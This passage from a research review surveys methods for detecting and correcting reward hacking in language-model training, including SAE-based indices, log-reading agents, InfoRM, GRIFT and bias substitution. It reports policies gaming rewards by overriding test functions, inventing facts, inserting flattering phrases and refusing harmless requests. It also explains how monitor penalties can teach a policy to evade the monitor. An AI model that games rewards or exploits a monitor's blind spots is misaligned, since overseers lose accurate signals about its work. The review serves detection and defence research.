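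$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method flags a feature if $\bar H_i > 0$ and $H_i > 2$. The researchers also compared the index with its values on random samples of ordinary responses, to check that chance would rarely produce such a high result.

This threshold can miss common features. Suppose a feature is either on or off and adds 1 point when on. If it is on in half of ordinary responses, then $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are both 0.5, so the index is only 1 even if every hacked response has the feature. The index for such a feature can exceed 2 only if fewer than 20% of ordinary responses have it. A feature for lists might therefore miss the threshold in a chat model that already uses lists often. Features with graded activations, such as one for verbosity, can still pass the threshold if they become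 unusually strong.

In a setting with length bias, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o described the passages that activated them most, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In a setting where the policy had become overcautious, 19 features fell into groups for refusals, hedging and stock safety phrases. These groups are more specific than a single length or caution score. A developer could use them to decide what to rewrite in a follow-up test.

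The researchers then used the total contribution of the flagged features, ignoring its sign, to separate hacked responses from others. They compared it with the proxy reward and with a simple heuristic for each setting. In the synthetic setting, a known reward stood in for true quality. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Setting | Proxy reward | Simple heuristic | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
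| Synthetic over-optimization | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length bias | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Length alone detects length hacking fairly well and takes almost no compute to measure, but the flagged features detect it better. If the scores of hacked and clean responses follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 catches about 31% of hacked responses at a false-positive rate of 5%, and one with an AUROC of 0.88 catches about 51%. Even the second figure is well below the 80% assumed in the earlier example of 10,000 rollouts. If 1% of rollouts are hacked, only about 9% of the responses flagged by the better detector would be hacked.

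The comparison also favors the flagged features because, of the three detectors, only this method had labeled examples of the hack. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels. If the classifier did as well, developers wouldn't need the SAE for detection, though it would still help them understand the hack.

Retraining provides better evidence that the flagged features matter. When the researchers trained the overcautious policy further on the reconstructed reward without its flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 10.8%. Subtracting the flagged contributions as a penalty lowered these refusals to 8.2%. Refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 90% or slightly above, so the features evidently contributed more to unnecessary caution than to safety. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating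 Reward Hacking During RL* cites evidence that penalizing a policy with a monitor can teach it either honesty or evasion.

Beigi and colleagues call their method a post-hoc audit and describe using it during training as an open challenge. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled hacks, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem and finding more cases of it than to giving the first warning of a new one.

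### Finding when hacking began

A monitor in a training run also has to detect hacking early. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests how well detectors can identify when hacking begins in CHERRL, the environment with known biases planted in an LLM judge. The biases include preferences for particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed output format.

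The onset of hacking is the first step at which the reward gap and the shortcut's frequency among top-scoring outputs both reach their thresholds. The researchers calculated the onset for 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result as the reference. A response earns either the whole 0.5-point bonus or none of it, so the gap reaches its threshold only when 16% to 24% of all outputs earn the bonus, depending on the threshold. A detector that matches the reference exactly therefore reports hacking only once it has reached about a fifth of the rollouts, which is later than ideal.

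By the end of training, the hacking had made the policy worse at following precise instructions. On IFBench, which tests this skill, a policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without any planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares general chat responses, the hacked policy scored 10.5 and the clean one 8.5, so developers who checked only Arena-Hard would have missed the problem.

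The main detector was a language model agent that could read the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from any training step, and write programs to analyze them. It could not see the clean rewards, the bonuses or the list of planted shortcuts. The researchers compared it with general coding agents and with a fixed monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers in three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The average error in the table covers only the runs in which a detector reported hacking.

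| Detector | Runs missed, out of six | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 20 |
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 28 |
| General coding agents | 0 | 33–70 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 72 |
| Fixed monitor with total scores | 3 | 100 |

The better specialized agent placed the onset of hacking within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. In the sixth, where the policy learned the format shortcut gradually, its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range of onsets that the 12 threshold pairs produced. A run of the agent cost about five cents on average, so developers could afford to use it regularly.

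The agent did better partly because it could compare different stages of training. In a typical successful search, it read early and late outputs, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it appeared at several steps, and then narrowed down when it spread. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single response but suspicious when it goes from rare to nearly universal. The fixed monitor judged each step separately and missed every HealthBench run, and giving it the total scores did not help.

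These results don't show how early the agent could have raised an alarm, because it read the logs of finished runs, including the steps after hacking had become obvious. Its estimate of step 86 for a run with a reference onset of step 91 therefore doesn't mean it would have given five steps' warning. To measure warning time, researchers would have to reveal the log gradually and record when the agent first raised an alarm. In one exploratory trial, an agent using a different model looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631, although the reference was step 116. The comparison also didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a clean run, because all six runs contained hacking.

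An agent could get the timing nearly right and still name the wrong feature. In the HealthBench run that rewarded blessing phrases, the better agent was seven steps late but described the problem as padding with commentary about the response. In the HealthBench run that rewarded self-praise, the larger agent was one step early but called the shortcut a format template. Developers who acted on those labels might remove the wrong thing from the judge's instructions. A counterfactual rewrite could catch such a mistake. In the blessing run, for example, removing the commentary but keeping the blessing phrase wouldn't affect the bonus.

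Even so, the CHERRL agent found every planted hack by reading only text and scores. This complicates the argument in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that tracking outputs is insufficient because a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little change in its overall probabilities. The survey favors monitoring the hidden states of the policy and the reward model. Hacks that depend on subtle factual errors might be harder to find than CHERRL's shortcuts, which are easy to see once someone compares enough outputs.

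### Reward models that change their minds

Hidden states can help when the text gives little away. In their study of preference instability, Liu and colleagues looked for cases where a reward model reversed a correct preference after an edit that left the substance of the responses unchanged. They used three kinds of edit:

- GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score, and kept going until the preference flipped.
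- The researchers added a warning to the better response and a line such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one.
- They inserted a trigger word into the prompt of a reward model that someone had deliberately trained to misbehave when it appeared.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to distinguish the edited pairs from the originals. Its input was the absolute difference between the two responses' internal activations, either as raw hidden states or as SAE features. On paraphrased pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.59 with raw states and above 0.98 with SAE features, for all four reward models. The added warnings and assurances were easier to detect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the classifier separated them almost perfectly even with raw states.

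The raw states still contain the information, since the SAE computes its features from them. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a response. If one unusual word strongly activates an SAE feature, that feature's average still shows it, but the same word may barely change the average of the raw states. A better way of combining the raw states across tokens might therefore close some of the gap.

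The experiment did not train a policy, so none learned to exploit these preferences. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of edit and dataset. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize its writing. Testing the classifier on paraphrases that did not flip the preference would help show whether it did. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring the features during policy optimization as future work.

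Detecting the edits was also much easier than undoing their effect. When the researchers suppressed the features that the edits had raised most, this restored the correct preference on the paraphrased harmlessness pairs only 26% to 44% of the time. The features that reveal an edit are evidently not always the ones that cause the reward model's mistake. A monitor could use them to flag a suspicious response, but developers would need a further test before attributing the response's score to a particular feature.

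### Outliers in a compressed representation

Detectors that don't name features have the advantage that nobody has to anticipate the hack. Miao and colleagues detect unusual responses with a specially trained reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a representation that should keep only what matters for human preferences. If $X$ is the text, $S$ the compressed representation and $Y$ people's preference, training maximizes

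$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to discard everything else. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of these representations for responses from before reinforcement learning. The squared distance of a new response $s$ from them is

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

This measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. Suppose the representation has two independent dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 0.5 from the mean in the first dimension has $d^2 = 0.25$, which is unremarkable. A response 0.5 from the mean in the second has $d^2 = 25$, far above the threshold of 9.2 for a significance level of 0.01. Euclidean distance would treat the two responses the same, and in the researchers'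 comparison it did not clearly separate hacked responses from normal ones.

Miao and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with ordinary reward models. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the starting one also declined late in those runs. When GPT-4 labeled individual responses, those it labeled as hacked were consistently outliers, while normal responses from the trained policies stayed close to the starting policy's responses. InfoRM could also be applied to responses from a policy training on a different reward model, so developers could use it only for monitoring.

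The labels are a limited test because GPT-4 looked for known problems, such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. The experiments show that InfoRM can flag familiar hacks without anyone naming them, but not that it catches unfamiliar ones. The compression step could also go wrong. If the preference data favor jargon, InfoRM may treat jargon as relevant to human preferences, and a policy that uses somewhat more of it could stay close to the original responses.

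The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. The researchers removed extreme responses from the reference set to make it fit a bell curve better, which could make other unusual but harmless responses look more extreme than they are. They also found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably indicate hacking, so developers would have to train InfoRM rather than apply the distance formula to the reward model they already have. They would also have to check how many clean responses the method flags.

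### Gradient fingerprints of the policy's reasoning

When a program checks the answers, the reward contains little to attribute, so a detector has to look at how the policy reached its answer. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested their method, GRIFT, on math and coding problems whose prompts contained a disguised hint to the correct answer, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a policy could answer correctly by guessing. In all three cases, the written reasoning could look plausible even if the policy had not solved the problem.

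GRIFT asks how the policy's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. To keep the computation small, it adds a few trainable parameters $\phi$ to five layers and calculates

$$g = \nabla_\phi\big[-\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad F = \frac{Mg}{\lVert Mg \rVert}$$

where $M$ is a fixed random matrix that shortens the gradient $g$ to a manageable list of numbers. The result $F$ is the response's fingerprint. The idea is that copying a hint and solving a problem use different computations, so they should leave different fingerprints even when the text looks similar. A standard algorithm divides the fingerprints into two clusters, and an expert inspects the 16 most central responses in each to decide which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, strong language models played the expert.

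To find out which responses had used the hint, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the answer was still correct. For the logic questions, GPT-5 judged the reasoning. They applied GRIFT to checkpoints saved during training and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks found. GRIFT scored around 80% on code and logic. A monitor that read the reasoning scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. A third method, TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the policy can give the rewarded answer, scored about 60% on both. On math, GRIFT detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints, before they became obvious in the text.

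An F1 score depends on how common hacking is. If half of the responses are hacked, a detector that flags every response scores 67%. GRIFT's F1 score on math fell once more than 90% of responses were hacked, because its clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. The same problem could arise when hacking is very rare, but the researchers mainly tested the period in between. GRIFT may therefore be most reliable while a hack is spreading, like the within-group share.

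The researchers also used GRIFT to select training examples. They stopped a math run before hacking took over, sampled responses with correct answers, and fine-tuned the policy on those GRIFT classified as clean. Of the responses GRIFT selected, 88% passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 71% of those TRACE selected. Accuracy without help from the hint rose from 30.5% to 37.1% after fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection, and to 32.0% after fine-tuning on a random selection of correct responses. The filter recovered only part of the loss, since a policy trained without hints from the start reached 48.4%.

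*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations (2026)* also examines the policy instead of the reward model, but it uses SAE features of the policy's activations during generation, which could flag a hack before the response is complete. The experiment compares a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking with one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, so a classifier may partly learn to recognize which data a model was fine-tuned on. A policy that discovers a hack by itself during reinforcement learning would be a harder test.

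### Comparing the detectors

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the last column of the table can't rank the detectors.

| Detector | What it reads | Labels it needs | Use during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking index of Beigi and colleagues | SAE features of a reward reconstructed from behavior | About 100–500 hacked responses | None; audit after training | AUROC of 0.86–0.91 |
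| Log-reading agents in CHERRL | Prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores | None | None; logs of finished runs | Found hacking in all six runs, with average errors of 20–28 steps |
| Fixed monitors in CHERRL | The policy's reasoning and answers, with or without scores | None | None; logs of finished runs | Missed three of six runs |
| Preference-flip classifier of Liu and colleagues | SAE features of the reward model for a pair of responses | Original and edited pairs | None; no policy training | AUROC of 0.85–1.00, against 0.54–1.00 for raw states |
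| InfoRM, by Miao and colleagues | Compressed representation in a special reward model | No hacked examples, but responses from the starting policy | Tracked over training steps | Outliers matched GPT-4's labels and increased as hacking emerged |
| GRIFT, by Wang and colleagues | Gradients of the policy's reasoning | 32 inspected responses | Applied to saved checkpoints | F1 of about 80% on code and logic |

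InfoRM and GRIFT came closest to monitoring a run as it progressed, but neither identifies which feature earned the reward. The hacking index does, but only after training and with labeled hacks. Developers could use InfoRM to select unusual responses during training, have people check a few hundred of them, and compute the index from the confirmed hacks. Errors in each step would carry over to the next. If InfoRM missed one kind of hack, for example, the labeled examples would not include it, and the index would be unlikely to flag the features responsible.

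CHERRL would be a good place to test feature attribution directly, because the planted bonus adds exactly 0.5 points to a response that earns it and nothing to any other. Without seeing the bonus, researchers could attribute the judge's scores by rewriting responses at each step, then check how soon the shortcut's estimated within-group share begins to rise. They could also run the same monitor without a planted bias to count false alarms. They should include shortcuts missing from the monitor's list of features, since a real policy may find one that nobody listed.

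## When removing one feature moves the pressure to another

Once an alarm has identified a spurious feature, developers can try to remove it from the reward, for example by subtracting points for length or editing the reward model so that length no longer affects its scores. The policy then trains on the corrected reward, which still has other flaws. Lamparth and colleagues show that such a correction can change how much the policy exploits another spurious feature without improving true quality. They call this bias substitution.

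### How a correction affects other features

The simplest correction uses the coefficients from a regression of reward on features. If $g_i$ is the coefficient of the flagged feature $\phi_i$, the corrected reward is

$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If developers repeat the regression on the same responses after the correction, the flagged feature's coefficient is zero and the others are unchanged. The correction passes this test regardless of how it affects the policy.

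Its effect on the policy depends on which features occur together in the policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models can write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they hedge and elaborate more. Length and expressed confidence may then be negatively correlated. Suppose the correlation is −0.6 and the reward is $0.5L + 0.2C$, where $L$ and $C$ are again standardized length and confidence. If both follow bell curves and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy's averages differ from the starting policy's by these numbers of standard deviations:

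| Reward | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.38 | −0.10 |
| Length removed | −0.12 | +0.20 |

Removing the length bonus makes answers 0.30 standard deviations more confident, although the bonus for confidence is still 0.2. The length bonus had favored long, hedged answers, which more than offset the bonus for confidence.

While optimization is weak, developers could forecast such a shift from the covariance between feature and reward that Shapira and colleagues used. In this example, the correction changes the covariance for confidence from −0.10 to 0.20. Developers could compute the covariance for every listed feature, using the corrected reward and the policy's current responses, to see which features are likely to spread next.

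Removing one feature from the reward can strengthen the pressure toward others, even uncorrelated ones, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose length, quality and confidence contribute independently to the reward, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5 points. The total has a standard deviation of 1.5, so 0.5 points from confidence add 0.33 to a response's advantage. Without length, the standard deviation falls to 1.12 and the same 0.5 points add 0.45, about a third more. The pressure toward quality grows by the same factor, as intended.

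### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether the average true reward changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature did:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
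| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for complete success because the policy is better than it would have been without the correction. Developers may not notice the second bias until it causes trouble in a later round of training.

Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. Or the feature may carry real information about quality, as length often does, so that removing any of its influence on the score does harm. Developers can find out which by trying fractions of the correction, such as a quarter or a half, and checking whether the true reward ever rises above its original level.

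The outcome can also depend on which responses developers used to estimate the correction. In one of the paper's worked examples, the reward for length follows a curve. A regression on unusually short responses gives length a coefficient of −1.40, while a regression on responses of average length gives 1.00. Correcting with the first estimate raises the true reward by 0.14, and correcting with the second lowers it by 0.10, even though the reward model and the starting policy are the same.

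### Why a fixed test set can't distinguish them

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, called the audit distribution, but training depends on the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the policy itself produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the score can use the true reward of every response in the set. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, regression coefficients and any combination of them, including the headline scores of RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

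The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same audit set. Each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality. The reward model adds up all three, but only quality counts toward the true reward. In the audit set, the three are uncorrelated. Only the starting policy differs between the cases, because length may be correlated with the other two properties in its responses. With $\beta = 1$, removing length from the reward has these effects:

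| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The policy's longer answers tended to be worse in the first case and better in the last, so in the last case the length bonus had been raising quality by accident. The audit set contains no information about either tendency, and any score computed on it is the same in all four cases.

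The proof's definitions count any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a welcome one like the fall in confidence in the second and third cases. The "contaminated" success here is therefore arguably better than the clean one. If the correlation had the opposite sign, confidence would rise instead, and the proof would work equally well. A monitor should therefore report the direction of each change.

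The theorem requires an audit set that differs from the starting policy's responses. If developers draw the audit set from the starting policy and know $\beta$, they can weight each response by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimal policy would do. This works poorly when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely gives. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\beta$, the effective sample size is about 37% of the number of responses. If the standard deviation is $3\beta$, 10,000 responses give an effective sample size of about one.

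Audit scores can still be informative, because the theorem shows only that they can fail. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against them. They compared each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench with how well its policy did, using the other reward models as stand-ins for the true reward. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers and 0.61 when they were used to train a policy with PPO. A reward model that does badly in an audit is probably worse than one that does well, but a good audit score doesn't establish that a particular correction worked.

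Another weakness of scores based on rankings is that they ignore scale. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but affects the optimal policy as much as doubling the KL penalty would. Standard GRPO cancels uniform rescaling when it divides by the standard deviation, but other algorithms may not. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

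### What would distinguish them

The second theorem states that measurements on the policies' own responses are enough to determine the outcome. Developers need the average true reward and the average of every listed spurious feature, both for the policy trained on the original reward and for the one trained on the corrected reward. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes, and the theorem is useful mainly as a list of things to measure.

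Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to select among many responses or to run a short training stage, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the test with a second starting policy from a different model family, because the starting policy alone determined the outcome in the first proof.

Measurements contain noise, so developers have to decide how large a change must be to count. Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes within the margin of error, but they deliberately don't correct for testing many features. If developers track 20 independent features and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, a fix that changes none of them still has a 64% chance of appearing to change at least one. Averages can also hide a harmful change. If a policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right,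 its average confidence may stay the same.

### A length penalty in training

To test whether substitution happens, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each penalty setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, sampling four responses per prompt, each up to 256 tokens long.

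They then measured accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and asked the policy how likely each of its answers was to be right. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the policy's correct answers to other questions and counted how often it switched to a wrong one.

| Measure | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
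| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy wrote shorter responses, stated higher confidence, answered fewer trivia questions correctly and was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by AUROC (the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one). All four changes were statistically significant, but the changes in MMLU accuracy and sycophancy were not. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence.

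The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mainly because accuracy fell by 0.15. Confidence rose by only 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging and that the reward model then favored the confident answers that remained. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model penalized hedging. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether stated confidence earned more reward in the policy's own responses, which counterfactual rewrites could show.

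Confidence also may not be spurious here, since an AUROC of 0.72 means that stated confidence carries some information about whether an answer is right. That AUROC was calculated across answers to different questions, though, and the paper defines a spurious feature by comparing responses to the same prompt, where the link between confidence and correctness may be weaker. If confidence is not spurious, the same results count as overcorrection.

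The stronger penalty probably did more than cancel a length bias. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, while the stronger penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than the starting policy's. The weaker penalty left responses at about their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to be conclusive with four seeds. Results also varied considerably under the stronger penalty, with a 95% confidence interval for accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. Repeating the experiment with a penalty matched to the measured bias, and with other policies and reward models, would show how often an ordinary correction causes this problem.

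Some evidence comes from other settings. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, applied the same kind of penalty to three larger language models with a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy still declined late in training, and the remaining problem appeared to be overcautious refusals. The paper gives examples of these refusals but does not measure whether the penalty increased them. The evidence from image classification is more direct. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one known shortcut made it rely more on another.

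A length penalty might also affect sycophancy in ways that the GRPO experiment didn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore favor endorsement. But when the researchers measured sycophancy by the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts instead, they found no reliable association with length.

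### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections for length bias on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had audited. The first was Fein and colleagues' probe, which removes a length direction from the hidden state. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so the test of the probe was not independent. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best one before and after correction.

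Across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones compared when picking a response, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the correlations within prompts and how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the original's, adjusted for length. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

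| Reward model | Correlation before | With curve | With probe | Win rate with curve | Win rate with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

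The curve probably failed within prompts because it also captured differences between prompts. If prompts that call for long answers tend to get higher scores, a curve fitted to all responses includes that difference in the length bonus and subtracts too much when comparing answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K, the curve instead left all five models favoring longer answers to the same problem. AllenAI's model picked a correct answer 67.9% of the time with the curve, down from 71.5% without it.

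The probe did better overall, but with AllenAI's model it made the selected answers worse, even though it brought the correlation within prompts close to zero as intended. Nobody measured the other spurious features, so the probe may have overcorrected, or selection pressure may have moved to one of them. The results for the curve are less decisive because its win rates were all within two points of 50%, the researchers used a single untuned setting, and even a length-adjusted win rate can change with length.

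### What mitigation papers have measured

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning, and concluded that none reported enough to certify a clean success. For five of the papers, there was evidence that true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the re-test above. Another twelve reported that the trained or selected responses improved, but didn't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

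This is a demanding standard, and a correction that doesn't meet it may still work well. For example, one of the twelve methods raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% while making its responses shorter. Most developers would want that improvement even if another bias grew slightly. The survey shows that substitution could have gone unnoticed, but not how often it occurred.

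*BiasReducer*, a later method, provides some evidence that developers can reduce two biases at once. Liu and colleagues used an edited reward model to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, and found that both verbosity and sycophancy fell without a loss of response quality. On tests of the reward models themselves, combining corrections for several attributes worked better on average than correcting for only one. These results suggest that developers can avoid substitution among the features they measure, although it could still occur in features they don't.

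### What a monitor has to watch after a correction

An attribution monitor that scores a fixed set of responses could stop flagging length before the policy has changed, because subtracting the length term immediately reduces the length coefficient on that set to zero. This is another reason to score current rollouts. The monitor also has to keep tracking the features that did not trigger the alarm.

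The correction itself changes those features' shares, before any further training. In the GRPO example above, confidence accounts for 11% of the variance in reward before the correction and 20% after it, only because length no longer contributes. Developers can measure this jump by computing the shares on the same rollouts with both rewards. Any further rise during training would then reflect a change in the policy's responses. GRPO does push harder toward confidence after the correction, but the jump doesn't mean the reward model has acquired a new bias.

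Developers can still make a serious mistake when they monitor several features. If they had monitored only length, sycophancy and MMLU accuracy in the length-penalty experiment, they would have seen shorter responses, no significant change in sycophancy and stable accuracy, and would probably have declared the correction harmless. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest that developers claim at most "no substitution within the measured panel," meaning among the features they measured.

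Closing exploits one after another may also keep training the policy to find new ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society (2026)* describes a similar pattern outside learned reward models, where language models search for loopholes in regulations. On rules taken from real history, reinforcement learning kept adapting after the environment closed earlier loopholes, and it found 61% of the known exploits, compared with 43% to 54% for three other search methods. It had no advantage on the synthetic or fictional rules. This suggests that tests with one planted bias may understate the problem, so developers should repeat the full set of measurements after every correction.

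The hardest requirement to meet is measuring the true reward, because developers can only estimate it and their choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the length-penalty experiment, TriviaQA accuracy indicates harmful substitution, but MMLU accuracy alone would indicate that quality hadn't changed.

Developers can reduce this risk by choosing several independent measures of quality before applying the correction, including at least one open-ended task. They also need a comparison run without the correction, because quality may rise or fall during training for other reasons. If a full second run is too expensive, they can branch a short one from the same checkpoint and compare the two policies after the same number of steps.

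## What happens when the alarm feeds back into training

Developers can also respond to an alarm by acting on the rollouts that the monitor flags, without changing the reward model. Training then depends partly on those flags, so the policy can learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes as well as the reward model's.

### Observing, screening and penalizing

Developers can simply observe, recording the monitor's flags without changing training. They can also screen flagged rollouts by dropping them from the update, or penalize them by subtracting from their reward.

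GRPO's arithmetic shows how much the policy can learn about the monitor in each case. Suppose a coding task gives 3.5 points to a program that passes its tests and 0.5 points to one that merely runs. The policy writes two hacks that pass and two honest programs that fail, and the monitor catches one of the hacks. With a penalty of 3 points, the advantages are:

| Rollout | Observing | Screening | Penalizing |
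|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, caught | 1.00 | dropped | −0.58 |
| Hack, missed | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Each honest failure | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 |

When developers only observe, the caught hack and the missed hack have the same advantage, so the update contains no information about the monitor. The penalty makes the caught hack less likely and the missed one more likely, which teaches the policy whatever distinguishes them. Screening gives the policy less information because it doesn't make the caught hack less likely. But it still raises the missed hack's advantage, so over many groups training will favor the kinds of hack that the monitor misses.

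Observing stops being free of influence once developers act on what they see, for example by abandoning a run and starting another. This influence is much weaker than a penalty, as the essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of training recipes produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers try random recipes until a model passes, the chance that this model is aligned is

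$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If they instead add the test to the training objective, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, nearly every model will pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned will probably stay near 10%. Retrying helps only if some recipes work. If only 1% of recipes produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance with retrying is about 2%. A commenter on the essay adds that real recipes probably tend to succeed or fail together, in which case retrying helps less.

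### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* provides the most detailed evidence on these choices. Wong, Engels and Nanda used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, in three environments with loopholes, running each setup with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, the policy could override the function that ran its tests. In the medical chat environment, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and agreeing with a wrong one earned half as much reward as a correct answer. The biography environment gave double weight to the number of factual statements, so the policy could gain reward by inventing facts. The policy found the loopholes without prompting or fine-tuning to encourage hacking.

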